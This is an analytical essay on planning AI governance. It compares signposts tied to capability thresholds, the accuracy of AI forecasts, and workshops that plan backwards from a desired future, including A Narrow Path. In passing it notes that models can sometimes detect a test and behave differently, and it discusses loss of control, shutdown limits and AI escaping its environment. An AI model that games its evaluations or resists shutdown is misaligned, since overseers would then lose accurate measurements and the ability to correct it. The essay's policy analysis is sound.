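The town could watch the sea level or flood damage. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that outside conditions such as sea level often give an earlier sign, because they are closer to the source of the change. Flood damage comes later and depends on many other things, but it may be more convincing because it is what people care about. A weak sign can justify a cheap response. For example, when signs appeared that the sea might rise faster than the Dutch Delta Programme had assumed, the programme did more research and left its plan unchanged for the time being.

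### Capability thresholds as signs

AI developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's, work similarly, with test results as the signs and stronger safeguards as the response. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in cyber security needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) records that during 2025 OpenAI raised its level for biology to High and Anthropic moved up to the third level of its own scale.

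Developers can add a margin, as the town does when it decides at 30 centimetres. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. It also called for a sixfold margin in effective computing power between the alarm and the danger. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, that margin would last about nine months.

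Haasnoot and colleagues judge signs by whether they are measurable, timely, reliable, convincing to the people who must act, and connected to the responsible institutions. A tide gauge does well on all of these. Tests of AI models are harder to interpret, as Anthropic found with its biological tests. Models can also sometimes detect a test and behave differently.

Some tests of AI systems stop working when they matter most. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few longer tasks.

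The connection to institutions is also weak. An AI developer can lose customers to a competitor when it adds safeguards, whereas a Dutch water authority doesn't lose customers to another authority when it raises a dike. The developer also tests its own models, pays for its own safeguards, and can rewrite the policy that ties the safeguards to the test results, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A legal threshold with outside testers would work better, but a legislature would have to pass the law before a model reached the threshold.

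### How AI forecasts have turned out

Planners would have less need for signs if forecasts of AI were accurate. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*. It compared actual progress on each measure with the scenario and found that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
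| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue at the end-of-2025 rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months between American companies |

The 65% comes from averaging by category, as the AI Futures Project preferred. Counting all fifteen predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The group graded its own work, though it chose the lower figure. Most of its predictions without numbers were on pace, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

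Participants in a separate survey had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench would reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81%. The shortfall partly reflects faults in the test, not only slow progress. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored as little as 84%.

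The same participants underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* had the leading company reaching $55 billion a year in 2026, and Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. But Anthropic's valuation in November was about half of the $2.5 trillion in the scenario. Scorecards can also go out of date quickly. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a 2024 essay that predicted very rapid progress, and found AI revenue well behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year. The scorecard put Anthropic at $19–20 billion in the spring, less than a third of what Reuters reported for July.

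Earlier forecasters had mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest that included MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The forecasters expected AI to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. It solved 50% by June 2022, close to the level they had expected three years later.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar comparison using forecasts from its 2022 tournament. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters a little less on AI progress,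 but it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version just over a year later, in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

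Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved a long way too. In 2020, Metaculus users thought general AI was about 50 years away, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By the end of 2024 their median forecast was 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then moved slightly earlier.

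Forecasting AI is difficult even a year ahead. The State of AI Report, which makes about ten predictions each year for the next twelve months, has graded 69 of them since 2018. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This record is weak evidence of skill or lack of it, because anyone can raise their score by making safer predictions. But a plan that needed one of these predictions, picked at random, to come true would have failed at least a third of the time.

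### What speed counts against

Fast change undermines long forecasts as well as long planned paths. A planner can't fix a forecast of AI just by moving every date earlier, because the errors go in both directions. Revenue and progress in mathematics exceeded forecasts, while valuations and some other measures fell short.

This matters more the further ahead people plan. If progress runs at 65% of the expected pace, something expected in two years takes about three, a delay most plans could absorb. Something expected in ten years takes more than fifteen, by which time a government may have changed several times. Rapid change is therefore a reason to make shorter commitments and revise them regularly, not to prefer forecasting to backcasting.

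A backcaster can reply that the goal may stay fixed while the path changes. If our couple lose a tenant for their spare room, they can still aim for a deposit of 60,000 euros and work out a new way to save it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* supports this reply, recommending that planners create a strategic vision of the future, commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. The reply works well for a limit such as "humans can shut down every AI system", which doesn't depend on any particular technology. It works less well for a detailed picture, since new technology may change what people want, and Lindblom expected goals to change as policy went along. Someone who works back from the same limit every six months is still backcasting, but can't expect one plan to last until the target date.

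### When the first clear sign comes too late

Lindblom's official can correct an error after seeing its results. But some errors in AI may leave nobody able to correct them, and others may take more time to correct than is available.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this problem. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's risks are hard to foresee until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to regulate. The pacing problem is that laws take years to pass while the technology keeps changing. The paper also reports a 2024 survey of 29 European experts on AI policy, who largely agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on how authorities apply and enforce them than on their technical details. The panel was small and included few people from industry, but the finding matters for adaptive methods because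 an authority without inspectors can't respond to even an early warning sign.

Planners can check whether a sign is early enough by comparing the warning it gives with the time they need to respond. Take METR's measure, and suppose that AI becomes dangerous in some respect once it can complete tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work. In 2026, both Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task was doubling roughly every four months. If a response takes *r* months, it has to start when AI can do tasks of

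160 × 2^(−*r*/4) hours

With a response time of twelve months, there are three doublings to go, so people have to start at 20 hours.

| Response | Time needed | When it has to start |
|---|---|---|
| A developer adds more monitoring | 2 months | 113 hours |
| A developer rebuilds its security | 12 months | 20 hours |
| A government passes and enforces a law as slowly as the EU did | 64 months | 9 seconds |

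The first response can wait for a sign. For the second, the sign would come when AI can do tasks that take a person 20 hours, a length at which METR's results are already unreliable. METR put one model at about 12 hours in February 2026, so on this trend, AI would have passed 20 hours around May. The third response would have had to start when AI could only do tasks that take a person nine seconds, which nobody would have regarded as a sign of danger.

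The 160-hour figure is invented, and danger may not depend on the length of tasks. The amount of warning also depends on the doubling time. If it were three months instead of four, a sign at 20 hours would give nine months of warning, too little for the developer that needs twelve. If it were eight months, the same sign would give two years. So a planner who uses adaptive methods still needs a forecast, but only of how fast one measure is changing.

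OpenAI first treated a model as High on its cyber security levels on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. Anyone who took the first announcement as a warning of the second had a little under seven months to prepare. That is enough time for a hospital to install software updates and practise working without its computers, but probably not enough to replace old scanners whose makers no longer fix the software.

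Supporters of adaptive methods have a good answer to part of this, which is that people can act before there is a clear sign. If a precaution costs 1 million euros and prevents a loss of 100 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%. OpenAI did something like this when it applied the High safeguards without being sure the model needed them.

But this works only for precautions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary. A ten-year halt to AI development would be a great loss if the danger turned out to be small, so governments will want strong evidence first, and strong evidence tends to come late. They can respond faster if they prepare, since they could agree on inspections now and decide about a halt later. But to know which preparations they need, they have to start from the halt, or whatever else they may one day have to do, and work back.

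### When a forecast is enough

Forecasting is still the best method when the horizon is short, the events are frequent, and the planner's decision has little effect on them. A hospital group deciding how many security staff to have on duty next month can count recent attacks and extend the trend. It doesn't need a long-term vision, and it can correct a mistake the month after. Insurers setting next year's premiums are in a similar position.

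A forecast can also be good enough when growth depends on things people have already ordered or started to build. An electricity company can estimate how much power data centres will use in two years by looking at building sites and grid connections. *AI 2027* did comparatively well on computing power, although the AI Futures Project is very unsure about the size of the largest training runs.

A forecast isn't enough to decide whether those data centres should exist. Someone also needs to check that a reasonable error in the forecast wouldn't change the decision. An electricity company that would build the same power line for 800 megawatts or 1,200 can go ahead. But present forecasts are too imprecise for a government that would allow a model with a 0.1% chance of disaster and forbid one with a 1% chance.

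### What speed means for each AI problem

For loss of control, change is too fast for a fixed path, but waiting for clear signs is worse, since the clearest sign could be the disaster itself. Planners can keep the limit on shutdown, revise the path to it every few months, and start measures that take a long time to set up, such as a register of data centres, without waiting for a sign. They can use adaptive methods to decide how often to test models or how many people should monitor them. People who expect small accidents to come well before large ones can rely more on adaptive methods, but only if somebody can stop development when the small ones happen.

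Adaptive methods suit cyber misuse well. Attacks provide new information every day, most of the damage is reversible, and hospitals can change their defences within weeks. Forecasts are useful for budgets and staffing. Equipment that takes years to replace is an exception, because hospitals need to decide on it before attackers have learned to exploit it.

An outbreak would be a very clear sign of biological misuse, but it would come very late. Governments can watch for earlier signs, such as suspicious DNA orders that suppliers have refused or trials in which AI helps beginners with laboratory work. These signs are rare and hard to interpret, so they are better for deciding when to tighten existing safeguards than whether to have any. Screening needs to be built into desktop DNA machines before such signs appear, because the machines last so long.

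An unlawful seizure of power may also come with little warning, since the people planning it will hide it. But the conditions that make a seizure easier change more slowly. Auditors could report every year how many military and government posts AI has taken over, and parliament could require new safeguards before the number passes an agreed level. The auditors must be independent of the leaders they are meant to restrain, or this warning may disappear when it is needed.

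Lawful concentration of power is easier to notice early, because companies publish their revenue, but the response can be too slow. If a company's share of the world's income doubled every year and a competition case took five years, a government that wanted to finish the case before the share reached 10% would have to start at 10%/2⁵, or about 0.3%. Few judges would consider a company that size a danger. A government could instead pass a law now that automatically applies stricter rules when a company's share reaches 1%, which would leave a little over three years to enforce them before it reached 10%.

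## What AI exercises that worked backwards have produced

A few groups have planned for AI by starting from a future they wanted. None of them had a similar group work from forecasts for comparison, so nobody can measure how much the method contributed. But we can still ask whether the planners needed the imagined future to think of each proposal, or whether other people were already proposing it.

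*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop held in Washington in June 2024 by RAND and the Long Run Institute, a group that applies history to present decisions. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger workshop about how much of an AI system developers should let others see, use and change. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (August 2025) consists of two scenarios for 2035. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) proposes a plan for surviving superintelligence. Andrea Miotti directs ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

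| Exercise | People | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND workshop | 12 participants | two versions of human flourishing in 2045 | themes for AI policy |
| Openness workshop | 75 registered participants | the world they want to live in ten years from now | actions and research questions in eight areas |
| AI Pathways | 2 writers, 26 named contributors | two often-mentioned directions for AI | two scenarios and a set of forecasting questions |
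| A Narrow Path | ControlAI staff | no superintelligence for at least 20 years | policies in three phases |

### Two good futures for 2045

Participants in RAND's AI exercise included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with the organisers. Participants in an earlier RAND study on eliminating US road deaths had all wanted that outcome before they arrived. The AI group had no such shared goal and no time to develop one, so the organisers supplied two scenarios.

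Rising Choir, one of the two scenarios, is adapted from a winning entry in a competition held by Foresight's Existential Hope programme. In this future, an AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people, who use it to decide on everything from drinking fountains to treaties. There are two robots for every person, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. RAND staff wrote the other scenario, The Singularis, as a less decentralised alternative. In it, people who have enhanced themselves with AI live peacefully with those who haven't, and both groups work ten hours a week.

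Lempert and colleagues deliberately set catastrophic risk aside and asked how powerful AI might create a good future. Their workshop therefore provides no evidence of how well people can work backwards from a limit such as "humans can shut down every AI system". It is more relevant to concentration of power, because the participants talked a lot about monopolies.

Each group took one scenario and spent an hour working out how the world had got there. The organisers asked them to imagine that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI had made people flourish, to the surprise of everyone who remembered 2025. They also asked what people had done between 2025 and 2030, what happened after that, and which surprises had helped or got in the way. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed a speaker from each group as if the book had just come out.

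The Singularis group found a path in which patients with chronic diseases ask for AI enhancements as treatment, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually go beyond curing disease. The participants noted that it would be difficult to decide who gets an enhancement and where treatment ends, since by their figure 60% of Americans have a chronic condition. Sport already has such a boundary, since athletes may control their diet as strictly as they like but may not take growth hormones.

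This depended on working backwards more clearly than anything else in the workshop, because people who start from present AI policy have little reason to think about medical regulators. The path also leads to a decision that a regulator could make fairly soon. When it approves the first such device for patients, it could state whether healthy people may have one too. The participants raised the question but didn't turn it into a proposal.

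The Rising Choir group spent much of its hour disputing the scenario. Participants pointed out that TikTok already shapes public opinion, but that a single company runs it. They doubted that a radically decentralised process would produce a tool like V.O.I.C.E., or that such a tool would give enough weight to experts.

### History at lunchtime

Staff of the Long Run Institute presented three cases from the 19th and early 20th centuries. The first covered machines that displaced workers, and how the resulting inequality fed political movements with very different ideas about redistribution. The second covered electricity and similar technologies, which raised productivity only in stages and set off stock market bubbles along the way. The third covered the American trusts, monopolies that strongly influenced markets and government policy.

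When the groups met again to rework their paths, the Rising Choir participants discussed how 20th-century institutions might have to change. They cited Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources without a government directing them, and imagined a worldwide commons with its own rules. They also considered a political or economic shock that turns people against central authority, and noted that this could end badly.

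After medicine, the Singularis participants discussed regulation. Some thought regulation had killed innovation in the railways, while others blamed the unions. The participants suspected large AI companies of proposing licences to keep out competitors, and worried that governments can get little expert advice from people outside those companies.

Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped to broaden the discussion. This is plausible, since someone who has just heard how much life changed after 1900 may find it easier to imagine an unfamiliar 2045. But by the afternoon, the participants had also raised their main objections and heard the other group's report, which could also have broadened the discussion. They had received 30 pages on the historical cases before the workshop, so the morning was not really a discussion without history. The organisers acknowledge that they did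 no formal evaluation, and suggest running several workshops, only some with historical cases.

The broader discussion also drew the Singularis group away from the path it had in the morning. By the afternoon, the group was discussing subjects that could have come up at any conference on AI regulation in 2024.

The same is true of most of the policy ideas from the day. Participants wanted rules that encourage innovation while protecting the public, and a new approach to competition law, because AI monopolies may form too quickly for the existing one. They wanted cooperation among many countries, not just between pairs of them. They feared that private investors would neglect long-term research, and some expected AI services to become essential utilities, required to be reliable and affordable.

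None of these ideas requires V.O.I.C.E. or enhanced humans. The ones about monopolies and investment closely follow the historical cases. Governments were also already trying to cooperate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) mentions summits in Britain and South Korea, the second of which took place three weeks before the workshop. Lempert and colleagues could answer that they were looking for policies compatible with many good futures, and that such policies will often be familiar. But the organisers don't report that participants tested the policies against each scenario, which they would have had to do to find out whether the policies were compatible with both.

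It is also unclear which ideas came from the participants. The account of the afternoon cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof that useful AI can cost much less than people thought. Most people learned this only in January 2025, seven months after the workshop, so the organisers may have added their own ideas afterwards.

### When the vision contains the answer

After a day of talks, participants in the openness workshop split into groups of seven to nine and imagined the world they wanted in ten years. The groups then listed actions that would lead to that world and questions that researchers should study. Of the 75 people who registered, 41 were academics, 15 came from nonprofits, 11 from industry, seven from government and one from a foundation.

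Their hopes had a lot in common: shared prosperity, social justice, democratic control of technology, power over one's own data, and a healthy environment. Smith and colleagues combined these into a vision in which people develop and govern AI as a "shared and open societal resource". Because this vision already includes openness, working backwards from it easily leads to openness. If the participants had started from prosperity and justice alone, they would have had to ask whether open models serve those goals better than, say, closed models that everyone can use cheaply.

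Many of the actions were also familiar. Participants wanted governments to require openness in the systems they buy, provide public computing infrastructure, and pay for the upkeep of open software. Smith and colleagues mention that France had already funded the developers of scikit-learn, a widely used open software library, under its national AI strategy of 2021.

### Familiar ideas in more detail

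The Foresight Institute chose two futures that people often mention but rarely describe in practical detail, rather than looking for new ideas. In the Tool AI scenario, developers build powerful systems that assist people and have little independence, and these systems provide many of the benefits that others expect from AGI. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) scenario, people build technology from the bottom up and put particular effort into defences. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviewing experts and collecting several rounds of comments.

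It is debatable whether this is backcasting. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* lists a Foresight course in which people use backcasting to design scenarios for 2035. But Foresight describes the two scenarios here as plausible futures and endorses neither. Readers have to work backwards themselves, by deciding which future they would like and what they could do about it now.

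The scenarios' detail is useful because it makes them easier to criticise. The d/acc scenario includes backup batteries and local container farms. One reader objected that batteries are far too expensive for storing several days' electricity, and that growing food under artificial light is very inefficient. Neither objection would have been possible if the scenario had only mentioned "decentralised technology". The same reader liked an idea from the Tool AI scenario, public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens. Alaska has paid its residents dividends from an oil fund since 1982, so the idea applies an existing institution to a new source of wealth.

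*A Narrow Path* is much closer to backcasting as Robinson described it. It assumes that AI could wipe out humanity and seeks a solution that would last at least 20 years and rely on cooperation between countries rather than one country imposing its will. It sets out conditions that the world would have to meet, then looks for policies to enforce them. Under these conditions, AI systems must not improve other AI systems, be able to break out of their environment, or have capabilities that nobody can limit. Their general intelligence must also stay below the level at which they would outperform people at most tasks.

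These conditions follow fairly directly from the goal. For example, a permitted system that could improve AI might help produce a forbidden one before the inspectors came back. In Phase 0, countries immediately adopt laws and set up institutions to prevent superintelligence. In Phase 1, international institutions stop rivalry between states or secret development by some group from making those measures collapse. Phase 2 uses the time to develop both a science of intelligence and AI that is safe by design. A one-year ban might not need Phase 1, but over 20 years even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up.

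Most of the measures were not new. Aguirre (2023) had argued against building superhuman general AI in a paper that he later revised as *Keep the Future Human*. Sam Altman had suggested to the US Senate in May 2023 that a government agency license powerful AI systems. Miotti and colleagues wrote that they had found no other comprehensive plan, and their contribution was mainly to connect the measures to conditions and put them in order. Several groups have since published plans with similar aims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty. In July 2026, a group that included two people who co-wrote the forward-looking scenario *AI 2027* published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

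### Signs of trouble

Participants who are still arguing halfway through about whether a future is believable probably won't produce much of a path, as happened with RAND's Rising Choir group. Backcasting may still have been the right method, because a facilitator can ask participants which assumption they would change, change it, and move on. Lempert and colleagues recommend letting participants write their own scenarios, even if the workshop then takes two days. That should reduce the arguments, but people who write a vision together may also avoid arguments by keeping it vague, as with the openness workshop's "shared prosperity", which hardly anyone there had reason to dispute.

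Some of the Rising Choir group's doubts were justified, but the participants had no forecast to help them decide which. To grow twentyfold in 20 years, the world economy would have to grow by about 16% a year (20^(1/20) ≈ 1.16). At its recent rate of about 3%, it would not double. Giving nine billion people two robots each would mean making 900 million robots a year, about ten times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. But the scenario's 90% fall in the cost of solar power and batteries over two decades is modest, since the prices of solar panels and batteries both fell by about that much in the 2010s alone.

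The participants also argued that China's population might fall to 700 million by 2060. In the United Nations' 2024 projection, it is about 1.2 billion in 2054 and falls below 700 million only towards the end of the century. Giving the group a page of such figures would have saved some time, and Lempert and colleagues want future scenarios to include more data.

Foresight also worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about milestones in both scenarios, which users can answer until 2030, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the eight people who wrote the best comments. If forecasters give an essential milestone a 5% chance, planners know that part of the path needs work. A separate project by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, also called AI Pathways, combined forecasts with four scenarios for 2030.

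Disagreement about what success means is more serious, and it can stay hidden until people have to choose measures. At the openness workshop, one proposal was to protect the developers of open models from legal consequences, and another was to hold developers liable for foreseeable harm. One group wrote both that openness should be compulsory and that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised people. Smith and colleagues deliberately did not seek consensus, because it can silence minorities, and they regard these tensions as findings. That is reasonable for a study of what people think, but a minister couldn't draft a law from both proposals, and the shared vision wouldn't help to choose between them. If a government needs a plan and participants disagree this much, it should settle the goal first or use explorative scenarios.

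People may also agree on a measure because they have different periods in mind, so two people who support the same policy this year could want opposite things by 2035. Nearly every expert interviewed for AI Pathways preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This surprised the reader who had criticised the batteries, because a ban on AI agents had received only one of 39 votes in a survey the reader had run on the same forum. But the survey question implied a permanent ban. Foresight Institute staff replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would keep open the option of building AGI later.

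A clear path can also contain steps that nobody is able or willing to take. A government that adopted Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* alone would hold back its own companies while others carried on. Soon after the plan came out, one critic warned that its conditions would be costly and its measures unpopular. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025) examined six of its policies and concluded that states would need more incentives to sign the treaty and that the policies on AI capabilities lacked technical soundness. The review was an entry in a short ControlAI policy sprint, not a thorough evaluation, but its point about incentives is a good one. A revised plan could work back one step further, to what would have persuaded the American and Chinese governments to sign. Without an answer, the plan would still be useful for campaigning, but a government couldn't rely on it.

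Steps can also be too general for anyone to carry out. The openness workshop's summary of its actions includes strengthening oversight and building public infrastructure, with no responsible organisation or deadline for either. Smith and colleagues report that groups sometimes gave up technical detail so that everyone could take part. Many of the actions also need a government to carry them out, but fewer than one in ten of the registered participants worked for one. Naming an organisation and a year for each action would have revealed this difficulty.
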